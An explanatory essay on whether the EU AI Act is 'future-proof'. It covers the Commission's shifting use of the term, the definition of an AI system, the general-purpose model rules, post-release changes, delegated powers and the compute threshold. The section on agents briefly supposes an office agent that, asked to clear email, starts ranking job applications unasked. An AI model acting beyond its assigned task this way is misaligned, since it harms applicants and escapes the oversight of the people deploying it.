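# The European Commission's claim that the EU AI Act is "future-proof"

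## What the Commission claimed and what "future-proof" can mean

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, then amended and adopted it. Parliament voted on 13 March 2024 for a text the institutions had already agreed, and the Council approved the same wording. The regulation is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission proposed amending it in 2025.

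The Commission has described the AI Act as "future-proof" since the day it proposed the law. In August 2026, the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a help page on complying with the Act, still contained the phrase "a flexible and future-proof regulation". A future-proof law is ordinarily one that stays relevant and workable as technology changes. But officials have applied the word to quite different features of the Act, and what counts as evidence for the claim depends on which feature they meant.

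The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, including certain kinds of social scoring and, with medical and safety exceptions, emotion recognition at work. A provider may sell a high-risk system only after assessing it against requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity. A system is high-risk if it belongs to a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical software (Annex I of the Act), or if its provider intends it for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas including education, employment and law enforcement. For chatbots and deepfakes, the Act requires that people be able to learn that they are dealing with a machine or with generated content. It places no obligations on other systems, such as spam filters. According to the European Commission's help page, the Commission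 estimated while preparing the proposal that these made up 85% of all AI systems.

A system's class therefore depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider states for it, and very little on the technique it uses. The exception is general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT, for which the co-legislators added separate rules during the negotiations.

### The wording from 2021 to 2026

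The Commission's proposal came with an explanatory memorandum, which has no legal force and is not part of the adopted law. The memorandum called the proposal "future-proof in its fundamental regulatory choices", including the principle-based requirements for AI systems. It also said that the definition of an AI system aimed to be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". A technology-neutral law regulates the uses and effects of a technology without naming or favouring particular techniques. The Commission hedged its claim about the definition ("aimed", "as possible") but not its claim about the fundamental choices. *Technology neutrality as a way to future proof regulation* (Ojanen, 2025), a study of nine policy documents on the Act, quotes both passages.

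The European Commission's *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a policy paper published the same day, gives three reasons for using the word "future-proof". The definition is future-proof "to the extent that it can cover techniques and approaches" still unknown. The framework is "future-proof and innovation-friendly" because it intervenes only where strictly needed. The high-risk rules are future-proof because new systems can be added to the high-risk class, though only "within certain predefined areas of use", which limits the promise a good deal.

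In the European Commission's launch press release, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, emphasised restraint: "Future-proof and innovation-friendly, our rules will intervene where strictly needed". The release also says the rules are based on a "future-proof definition of AI", a phrase repeated almost word for word in the summary of the bill in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Two days after the launch, Lucilla Sioli (2021), the Commission's director for AI, wrote in her webinar slides, *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, that the definition should be "as neutral as possible".

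The questions and answers that the Commission issued with the proposal use the term differently. EACCNY's *New rules for Artificial Intelligence*, a copy posted by the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York with the Commission's compliments, puts "(future-proofing)" after a sentence about the list of high-risk uses, which officials can review as uses of AI evolve. Within a single day, the Commission had therefore applied the term both to a definition that was meant to stay the same and to a list that was meant to be updated.

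During the negotiations, others used the word for their own purposes. In a 2022 draft opinion for the European Parliament, the industry committee's rapporteur wanted the law to account for future changes in "the industry and power of AI", and proposed market monitoring and foresight by a European AI board. In The Parliament Magazine's *The best way to regulate artificial intelligence*, a contributor working on the bill promised to "future-proof the AI Act" and also to set clear oversight over later changes to the definition. Planning for such changes is hard to reconcile with a definition that is already future-proof. Parliament as a whole sided with the Commission. With its 2023 negotiating position, it announced that it wanted a technology-neutral, uniform definition "that could be applied to future AI systems", a line that Ojanen also quotes.

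According to Ojanen, the Council, by contrast, joined the AI industry in asking for a narrower, fixed definition based on machine learning, for the sake of legal certainty. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2023) used the Commission's own term to support this position, including a more "focused" definition among its recommendations for making the Act "truly future proof".

Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Commission published a new set of questions and answers, which a trade association reposted as EuPC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). One question reads: "Is the AI Act future-proof?" The Commission had written the question itself, so a plain yes was available. It gave a list of devices:

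- The Act sets out levels of risk and clear definitions, including for GPAI.
- It states the results that high-risk systems must achieve and leaves the technical solutions mainly to industry-driven standards.
- The Commission can amend parts of it by delegated and implementing acts, measures that do not need a new law. The examples are the computing threshold for the most capable GPAI models, the criteria for classifying such models, and the arrangements for test schemes.

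The first item, clear definitions, does little to make the law future-proof. Clarity helps companies comply today, but it doesn't by itself ensure that a definition will fit future technology. The other two items do make the law flexible, by moving decisions out of the legislative text. This answer omits the high-risk list, which was the Commission's example of future-proofing in 2021. The old sentence about reviewing that list appears elsewhere in the EuPC copy, without the bracketed word.

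According to Ojanen, the adopted Act uses the term "future-proof" only once, in Recital 138, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. Under this recital, every member state should ensure at least one regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies test AI systems under official supervision before selling them, so that the legal framework "promotes innovation, is future-proof and resilient to disruption". The recital does not use the term about the definition or the powers of amendment. The Commission's proposal already had nearly the same phrase.

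Since then the Commission has continued to emphasise flexibility. In a slide, Wahal (2025), a legal officer in the Commission's AI Office, credits future-proof legislation to "standards, codes of practice and delegations". In a later version of its questions and answers, online in April 2026, the European Commission called the framework "easy and quick to adapt", where the 2023 version had included a question about whether it was future-proof. On the help page, the word "future-proof" appears in the answer to a question about whether to expect revisions soon. The European Commission concedes there that in general only the legislative procedure can change the Act, but says it can itself adapt the list in Annex III and the computing threshold. Elsewhere the page gives the later deadlines that the co-legislators adopted through that procedure in June 2026, but the answer about revisions does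 not mention them.

### Where the idea comes from

Lawmakers who regulate a new technology face the Collingridge dilemma. Early on they cannot foresee the technology's effects, and by the time the effects are visible, it has spread too far to regulate easily. Technology neutrality is one response. Ojanen traces the principle in EU law to telecommunications, where regulators, under the 2002 framework directive, were not to discriminate between competing networks and were to be wary of regulating emerging markets. Legislators expected competition to make much of the regulation unnecessary. On the whole, the framework worked well as the sector changed.

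The principle then became part of the Commission's general method. Its Better Regulation Toolbox, the handbook for officials who draft EU laws, lists technology neutrality as a design instrument under flexibility and future-proofing. The Commission's *Better regulation* (2021), a policy paper from the same month as the AI proposal, promises strategic foresight so that EU legislation is "fit for the future". An official drafting the AI Act in 2021 was thus using standard Commission vocabulary, which may explain why nobody defined it.

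The AI Act relies on two kinds of neutrality. One concerns what the law covers, as in a definition of AI that names no technique, and the other concerns how companies comply. AIhub's *European Commission proposes new rules and actions for artificial intelligence* (2021) explains the second kind through the machinery regulation proposed on the same day as the AI Act, which sets essential health and safety requirements without prescribing a technical solution.

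Technology neutrality, a principle from telecoms, may not suit AI. Unlike a telephone network, a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and Ojanen argues that a model's size and architecture directly affect how risky it is. A law that ignores the technology may therefore miss the source of the danger. Even where neutral drafting works, its broad terms give companies less certainty and leave more of the real decisions to agencies, standards bodies and courts.

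Ojanen separates two senses in which neutrality can make regulation future-proof. The law itself can last because broad terms do not go out of date, and it can leave room for innovation because it does not tie companies to today's solutions. In the nine documents, civil society groups stressed durability, industry stressed room for innovation, and the EU institutions tried to have both. Vestager's launch statement and Recital 138 lean towards innovation. The two aims can conflict, because a law that rarely intervenes may leave innovators alone for decades and still fail to deal with a new danger.

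For the lasting law, which is Ojanen's main concern, the article applies three tests:

- **Scope:** can the law take in technologies that emerge later? Ojanen thinks the broad definition helps, and that the decidedly non-neutral GPAI rules help as well.
- **Anticipation of risk:** can regulators see new dangers coming? Here the verdict is cooler, since the high-risk rules concentrate on "reasonably foreseeable" risks and rely heavily on monitoring after a product is on sale.
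- **Lasting enforcement:** will institutions keep supervising and applying the law? The AI Office and the scheduled reviews count in the Act's favour, but Ojanen suspects that a deregulatory political climate may be the greatest threat to it.

### Three readings of the claim

Ojanen's tests measure how future-proof the Act is. Judging the Commission's claim also requires establishing what the Commission asserted, and the official wordings can be read in three ways.

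On the *no-amendment reading*, the Act, or at least its main choices, will not need amending. This is the boldest reading and the easiest to check, because a substantial amendment within a few years counts against it.

On the *scope reading*, "future-proof" means that the Act will cover new technology when it arrives. But meeting the definition of an AI system brings few duties by itself. A new kind of system could meet the definition and still be among the 85% with no obligations if its intended purpose is not on any list. Useful coverage therefore depends on both the definition and the risk classes.

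On the *updating reading*, "future-proof" means that the Commission can update the Act quickly through powers the Act itself gives it, without a new law. Amendments made through those powers are consistent with the claim. A needed change that those powers could not make, or could not make in time, would count against it.

The same event can support one reading of "future-proof" and weaken another. If the Commission raised the computing threshold by delegated act, that would weaken the claim that the Act doesn't need amending but support the claim that it can be updated. Anyone who doesn't specify which meaning they intend can count both stability and change as proof of success.

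| Official wording | What "future-proof" refers to | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, April 2021 | Fundamental regulatory choices | No-amendment, for the core of the Act |
| Proposal, policy paper and press release, April 2021 | Definition of AI | Scope |
| Vestager, April 2021 | Intervening only where needed | None of the three; room for innovation |
| Questions and answers, April 2021 | Reviewable high-risk list | Updating |
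| Parliament, 2023 | Definition for future systems (without the word itself) | Scope |
| Questions and answers, December 2023 | Definitions, standards, amending powers | Mainly updating |
| Recital 138, 2024 | Regulatory sandboxes | None of the three; room for innovation |
| Help page, August 2026 | Annex III list and computing threshold | Updating |

The reading that the Act would never need amending has the least support. Apart from the line about fundamental choices, the closest support is in the 2021 policy paper, where the European Commission recalls that Parliament and the EU's heads of government had asked for legislation that would "stand the test of time". The proposal provided for a Commission review five years after the rules began to apply, according to the European Parliament summary, so its drafters allowed for change. Critics who cite the 2026 amendments as a refutation are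 therefore arguing against the ordinary meaning of "future-proof" more than against anything the Commission wrote. But the Commission chose the term, whose ordinary meaning is stronger than the Commission's own explanations of it.

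## The definition of AI and the late rules for general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software built with certain techniques that generated outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives set by people. An annex listed the techniques, as Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021) explained, in three groups: machine learning, in which software learns from data; logic- and knowledge-based methods, which draw conclusions from encoded expertise; and statistical approaches. A list of techniques is hard to reconcile with technology neutrality, but according to Clifford Chance's *The Future of AI Regulation in Europe and Its Global Impact* (2021), the Commission could update the list as markets and technology changed. The definition that officials called future-proof therefore relied partly on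 later amendment.

The co-legislators dropped the list, and Annex I of the adopted Act contains product-safety laws instead. Article 3(1) now follows the definition of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which depends on whether a system infers from its input how to generate outputs. The change also removed the Commission's power to amend the definition. The Commission can issue guidelines on the wording, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle its meaning. The definition thus moved from relying on the updating reading of "future-proof" to relying on the scope reading.

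### The final wording, element by element

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements.

| Element | What it takes in | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Anything that computes, including quantum and even biological computers | Nothing that runs on a machine |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Systems that produce an output nobody specified exactly, even if a person types in the input | Systems that work only under full manual control |
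| "may exhibit adaptiveness" | Systems that go on learning in use | Nothing, because "may" makes this optional |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that developers encode, and goals that observers can only deduce from behaviour | Nothing |
| "infers ... how to generate outputs" | Machine learning, and reasoning from encoded knowledge | Software that only follows human-written rules, and some simple statistics |
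| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Output of almost any kind | Very little |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Robot arms, but also data flows and other software | Purely passive systems |

The definition of AI no longer requires objectives to be human-defined, as it did in 2021. This matters for language models, whose goals arise partly from their training data.

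Most of the exclusions come from the word "infers". Recital 12 names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that enable inference, so two of the three groups from 2021 remain as explanation, but the third, statistics, does not. Under the guidelines, the definition does not cover a dashboard that charts past sales, a chess program that picks moves with fixed rules, or a forecast that repeats last week's average temperature. It also excludes some uses of machine learning, such as a weather simulation in which a learned model only speeds up the cloud physics calculations.

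This lower boundary is inconsistent. The European Commission counts "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, yet excludes the chess program, which works by search. It also treats many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. If officials applied that test strictly, today's AI would eventually fall outside the definition, because every technique becomes established in time. But these problems affect old and simple software. It is hard to think of a plausible successor to today's leading systems that the wording would not cover, so the Commission's claim holds up well on that narrow point.

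Some critics thought the definition too broad. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that the real concern was machine-learning systems that nobody can interpret, and that the Act would also cover many AI systems that needed no regulation. It called this a breach of technology neutrality. Ojanen finds that charge hard to follow, because a law confined to uninterpretable machine learning would treat one technique more strictly than others, such as symbolic reasoning. The think tank was in effect asking for a technology-specific law. Supporters of the broad wording added that a narrow definition would have missed systems that threaten people's rights, since a knowledge-based system that wrongly rejects a job applicant does the same harm as a neural network that does so.

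The objection that the definition is too broad is still partly valid, because firms with older software bear the cost of working out whether it counts as AI. But the Act imposes no obligations on most AI systems, so the broad definition is tolerable. For the same reason, the definition alone could not deal with general-purpose models.

### One model, two uses

A chatbot built on a large language model is plainly an AI system, but in the 2021 design the main duties depended on its intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of definitions on the Act's official website, the provider specifies that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

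Suppose one company uses a language model to build an assistant that suggests recipes based on what users have in the fridge. Annex III doesn't cover cooking, so the company mainly has to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. A second company uses the same model to build a recruiting tool. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a version that sends the model a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Annex III covers recruitment, so the second company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although nobody has altered the model. The tool remains high-risk even if a recruiter checks the shortlist, because the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat human involvement as irrelevant to the classification, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

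This is a sensible way to sort products, because a bad recipe matters less than an unfair rejection. But the recruiting company has to answer for the accuracy and robustness of a model that it did not train and may be unable to inspect. The model's developer could improve both, but it has stated no sensitive purpose. If the developer supplies only the model, even the broad definition doesn't cover it, because according to the European Commission's FAQ, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

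*Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of technology, warned that one flaw in a general-purpose system can spread to every application built on it. Researchers had already found an anti-Muslim bias in one such system. That bias might never show in a recipe assistant, but in a recruiting tool it could keep people from getting jobs.

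Some cases fall between the two, such as when a company licenses a general assistant for all its staff and some in human resources use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into regulated providers.

In May 2026 the Commission proposed to settle part of this by interpretation. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a provider that presents its system as broadly applicable, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, as intending those uses, which makes the system high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not change this if the provider's advertising promotes such uses. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026),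 a law firm's briefing, therefore advises providers to word contracts and promotional material carefully. The draft makes the rule harder to evade, but the risk class still depends on what the provider writes. A provider can avoid the high-risk class by excluding hiring in all its materials, even though its system can rank CVs as well as before.

### How legislators came to regulate the models

Member states noticed the problem within months of the proposal. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, circulated a draft with a separate article on general-purpose AI systems. Under this draft, unlike the eventual law, selling such a system would not by itself bring it under the Act, and the duties would fall on whoever gave it a sensitive purpose. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation, warned that leaving these systems out would put the whole burden on companies downstream, which might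 find compliance technically impossible. In a draft opinion for the legal affairs committee, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested that the Act cover them.

The Future of Life Institute took up both proposals in March 2022. It wanted providers of general-purpose systems to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the other high-risk requirements as far as possible. Providers would also have to assess foreseeable misuse and have an outside body check that their systems meet the requirements (a conformity assessment). The institute argued mainly that companies can apply such software to new fields "much faster than the EU can adopt new acts".

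OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 6 December the Council adopted its negotiating position, which extended high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could be used for high-risk purposes, but only after the Commission had specified how in an implementing act. Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 went further and shifted the focus from systems to the "foundation models" they are built on. Developers would have to assess and reduce risks, check their training data and register their models, regardless of how the models were later used.

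In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy argued that a two-tier regime for these models would violate the Act's technology neutrality, because the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". DOT Europe, an industry association, and other signatories made much the same argument. The three governments wanted codes of conduct instead. *Is the EU AI Act future proof?* (Defossez and Napier, 2026) reports that they also feared heavy regulation would stifle start-ups such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

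The December 2023 deal kept two tiers of rules. All providers of GPAI models must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of GPAI models with systemic risk, which the Act identifies mainly by the amount of computation used in training, must also evaluate and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. The recruiting company in the example can now expect the developer of its model to tell it about the model's capabilities and limits.

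The Council, a member of Parliament and at least two outside organisations had all addressed general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released, and a Council position adopted six days after the release can hardly have been a reaction to it. Some rules on general-purpose AI would therefore probably have reached the final Act anyway, although ChatGPT is often said to have forced them on the legislators. The shift from systems to models, with duties for developers that apply regardless of use, came after the release. The order of events doesn't prove why the legislators made this shift, but it is plausible that a chatbot millions of people had tried made those duties politically urgent.

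The earlier warnings do not help the Commission's case. OpenAI presented GPT-3, a large language model that could perform many different tasks, in 2020, the year before the Commission proposed the Act. The proposal had no proper place for this existing technology, which is a worse failing than not foreseeing a new one.

### Two verdicts on the late rules

One conclusion is that the design failed its first test before it became law. In the proposal's memorandum, the Commission had called its fundamental regulatory choices future-proof, and the most fundamental of them was to regulate AI by use. Less than three years later, the negotiators added rules that do not depend on use. A defender of the Commission can reply that a proposal is only a draft, and that the legislative procedure exists to find such gaps. That is a fair defence of the process, but it doesn't justify calling the proposal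 future-proof before anyone had tested it.

Ojanen views the adopted Act more favourably, arguing that the GPAI rules depart from neutrality, as the three governments said, but that this makes the Act more durable. Without these rules, it would have been "severely outdated", because the risks of a general-purpose model are not confined to any one use and may call for intervention while the model is still in development. Ojanen judges a rule by whether it widens or narrows what the law can cover as technology changes, and neutral drafting is only one way of widening it.

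The two conclusions are compatible, since one concerns the proposal and the other the adopted text. Ojanen's conclusion seems right about scope. The three governments were correct that the rules single out one class of technology, but they treated neutrality as an end in itself, and neutral rules do little to help a law last if they leave out the most important systems of the day.

Defossez and Napier are much harsher than Ojanen, describing the GPAI rules as perhaps the Act's most glaring structural weakness. They disagree partly because Ojanen compares the rules with a law that had none, while Defossez and Napier compare them with the stronger proposals that the negotiators watered down.

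The GPAI rules are also less tied to one technology than either camp suggests. The European Commission's text of Article 3 defines a GPAI model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many distinct tasks competently. It mentions a training method, self-supervision at scale, only as an example. In applying the definition, the Commission uses a more technical rough test. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions, so a new kind of model could still qualify.

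### Systems that change after release

The GPAI rules apply to models, while AI systems still get their risk class mainly from their intended purpose. Defossez and Napier consider this the Act's deepest flaw. They argue that the Act fixes a system's class when it goes on sale, but advanced systems keep changing afterwards. Their example is a customer-service chatbot that starts out with no special duties. Six months later it analyses customers' sentiment, flags "problematic" users, decides whom to serve first and draws on sensitive data from other systems. They conclude that it has "almost certainly" become high-risk, but that nothing in the Act reclassifies it automatically.

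The example is weaker than it looks, because a system belongs in Annex III only if it matches a specific listed use, and ranking customer complaints is not obviously one. Reading sentiment in typed messages is not "emotion recognition" as the Act defines it either, since that requires biometric data. The chatbot might do real harm and still not be high-risk, but that would point to a gap in the list more than to a frozen classification. People would also normally decide some of the changes, such as connecting the chatbot to other databases.

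Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on all the duties of a provider. The same applies to a company that makes a "substantial modification" to a system that is already high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system then needs a new assessment.

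Schnurr tests these rules on a retailer that has bought an assessed system for screening job applicants. (The paper comes from the think tank CERRE, in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.) The retailer starts using the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. That is probably a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

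- The retailer retrains the system on the past year's applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- The retailer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's own settings.
- The vendor replaces the underlying GPAI model with a newer one.

Under Article 43(4), changes in a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider planned for them and documented them in the first assessment. This gives providers a reason to describe expected changes broadly. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could consider checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial one, but also recommends that routine updates stay outside the regime.

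Defossez and Napier thus overstate their case where people deliberately change a system, because many such changes fall under Article 25, which the pages of their article on static classification do not discuss. Their argument is stronger where a system changes without anyone deciding to change it. Intended purpose depends on what the provider has written, and a system's behaviour can drift a long way without anyone rewriting the instructions. A system that began outside the high-risk class also has no earlier assessment to compare it with. The European Commission writes that "in principle" the evolution of an AI system has no legal implications, but it makes exceptions for high-risk systems.

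A system's risk can change even when nobody has changed the system. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' surgical risk and another uses the scores to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan declared in advance, so the change does not count as a substantial modification. But the scores now mean something slightly different, and the ward alarms may become less reliable. The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so these answers rest on the text and draft guidance, and there is no enforcement practice yet to test them.

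### What the Commission says about agents

The same problem is more acute for AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as calling other software. The European Commission says in its FAQ that the Act's existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent typically contains a GPAI model and counts as an AI system, so the bans on harmful manipulation apply, as do the transparency rules where an agent deals with people or generates content. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also decide whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. But the Commission describes its views on agents as "only preliminary at this stage" and says it will consider further strategies if they prove necessary.

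Under the draft guidelines, the Commission would also classify agents and the decision-making system they supply with data as a single AI system, according to Wilson Sonsini. A company could not avoid the high-risk class by dividing a hiring decision among several agents.

An agent may also enter a sensitive field without being asked to. For example, a company might give an office agent access to its internal systems and ask it to clear a backlog of email, and the agent might start ranking the job applications it finds there. If the provider sold the agent as suitable for anything, it would probably be high-risk from the start under the draft guidelines. If the provider had consistently excluded hiring, the ranking would fall outside the agent's intended purpose, and Article 25 would apply only if someone had changed that purpose. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to such cases and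 asks the AI Office to clarify whether the agent's provider or the company using it is responsible.

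## The Commission's powers to update the Act

The Commission can publish guidelines on who is responsible when an agent strays into recruitment, but only a new law can change Article 25 itself. The co-legislators did give the Commission power to amend other parts of the Act by delegated act, and the claim that the Act is "future-proof" now rests mainly on this power. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first of its yearly reviews, calls the Act "a flexible and future-proof legal instrument" because certain rules can be adapted to new technology, new uses and emerging risks.

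### How a delegated act works

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law can empower the Commission to supplement or amend the law's "non-essential elements" through delegated acts. Only the legislators can decide the essential elements, and the law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of each delegation. Implementing acts, by contrast, set uniform conditions for applying a law without changing its text.

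Article 97 of the AI Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* reproduces as amended in 2026, lays down the procedure:

1. The Commission consults experts whom the member states have designated.
2. It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this to six.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

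Either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting to it, but the treaty makes objecting difficult. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, not just those who vote, and the Council needs a qualified majority of member states. Neither can amend the act, so they must accept or reject it whole.

The original delegation runs for five years from 1 August 2024. It then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months before the period ends. Either institution can also revoke a power at any time, although delegated acts already in force remain valid.

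Once the Commission has drafted an act, the procedure normally adds three to six months. That is much faster than the AI Act itself, which took more than three years. But the advantage over ordinary legislation is smaller when legislators move quickly, as they evidently can when a deadline is close. The Commission proposed the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, on 19 November 2025, and the two institutions signed it on 8 July 2026, less than eight months later.

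### What the Commission can and cannot change

*EU AI Act unpacked #15* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, describes the Act as leaving more room for secondary legislation than any other regulation. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the member of Parliament Axel Voss, counted 130 tasks for the Commission in an article-by-article review, including eight groups of delegated acts and nine of implementing acts. The 2026 law added two delegated powers and removed several powers to adopt implementing acts.

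| Part of the Act | Can the Commission change it by delegated act? |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses within the eight existing areas of Annex III | Yes, under Article 7 |
| Conditions that exempt a listed use from the high-risk class | Yes, under Article 6, given concrete and reliable evidence |
| Computing threshold for GPAI models with systemic risk | Yes, under Article 51 |
| Criteria for designating such models (Annex XIII) | Yes, under Article 52 |
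| Annexes on technical documentation and the EU declaration of conformity | Yes, under Articles 11, 47 and 53 |
| Whether an outside body must assess more kinds of Annex III system | Yes, under Article 43 |
| Definition of an AI system (Article 3) | No |
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | No |
| New areas in Annex III | No |
| Main duties of GPAI providers | No |
| Dates of application (Article 113) | No |

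The Commission cannot update the definition of AI by delegated act, contrary to some commentary. That power disappeared with the 2021 list of techniques. Article 97 names every provision under which the Commission may adopt delegated acts, and it does not include Article 3, which contains the definition, or Article 5, which contains the prohibitions. The Commission accepts in its review that only legislation can change the prohibitions. Zenner's list contains a smaller error. It extends Article 7 to Annex I, but the article covers only Annex III.

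Some of the powers in the table are considerable. Under Article 6, a system with a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission could bring many systems under the full requirements by deleting such a condition. Under Article 43, it could require providers of recruitment tools, who now assess their own systems, to have an outside body assess them.

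The Commission can add a use to Annex III only if the use belongs to one of the annex's eight areas and poses a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed. The Commission interprets this as requiring evidence of a comparable risk, so technological novelty or public concern is not enough. To remove a use, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection.

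Two cases from the Commission's review show when the first condition limits its powers. Some respondents wanted AI for debt collection on the list. The Commission thinks this could fall under the existing areas of essential services or justice, so it could probably add the use itself if it found enough harm. Others, including a member state, worried about chatbots that offer emotional support or companionship. The Commission found that most self-help chatbots match no listed use unless they also do something like recognise emotions. A companion chatbot for lonely adults does not obviously fit any of the eight areas. If it fits none, the Commission would have to propose a law to add it, even with clear evidence of harm.

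The Commission may not be able to use this power yet. In 2026 the co-legislators postponed most of the chapter on high-risk systems, including Article 7. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for Annex III systems. A lawyer could argue that the Commission may act sooner, because Article 97 confers the power from 1 August 2024, but the plainer reading is that it has to wait. If so, the power that the Commission labelled "future-proofing" in 2021 will have been unavailable for the Act's first three years and four months.

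### The reviews under Article 112

The European Commission's *Article 112*, the official text of the review clause, sets a timetable for checking whether the Act needs updating. Every year the Commission must assess whether the list of high-risk uses or the list of prohibitions needs amending. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must consider whether to add areas to Annex III, extend transparency duties to more systems, and improve supervision. It must report on the whole Act by August 2029. The Commission must propose amendments "if necessary", so a review can end without any.

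The first yearly report reached the Council on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. The Commission had consulted the member states, collected 547 responses from companies, civil society and others, and reviewed 3,791 incidents in a database that the OECD compiles largely from media coverage. It set aside almost half of the incidents because other EU laws covered them well enough or they fell outside the Act. It examined about 30% in detail. Roughly two thirds of those concerned prohibited practices or similar ones, and the rest fell within Annex III areas.

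The one clear gap the review found was that the prohibitions did not cover systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. The co-legislators closed this gap in the 2026 law. The Commission proposed no change to Annex III, but it marked several uses for monitoring, including companion chatbots, debt collection and political disinformation. About a fifth of respondents had asked for additions to the annex. Many member states saw no need for any, mainly because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and nobody had experience with them.

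That caution is understandable, but it slows updates. The incident data stopped at 31 May 2025, so the evidence was almost a year old when the report came out. Postponing the high-risk rules also delays practical experience with them. Once they apply, enforcement will mostly produce experience with uses already on the list. The Commission has asked national authorities to look out for systems that fall within a listed area but match no listed use. How well this works will depend largely on whether the authorities have enough staff.

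### The computing threshold

The threshold for the most capable GPAI models is the best test of the updating powers, because it is a single number, the Commission can change it, and AI has advanced considerably since the negotiators chose it. Under *Article 51* of the Act, a GPAI model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

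Recital 111 of the Act explains the reasoning behind the threshold. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They are hard to measure before people use a model, and when the Act was adopted, training computation was one of the relevant approximations. The count includes all computation meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under the recital, the threshold is "initial" and the Commission is expected to adjust it.

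Anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate the figure:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it processes. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

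Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is larger, with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and the estimate counts only those. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Both estimates leave out the later stages of training, which add to the totals.

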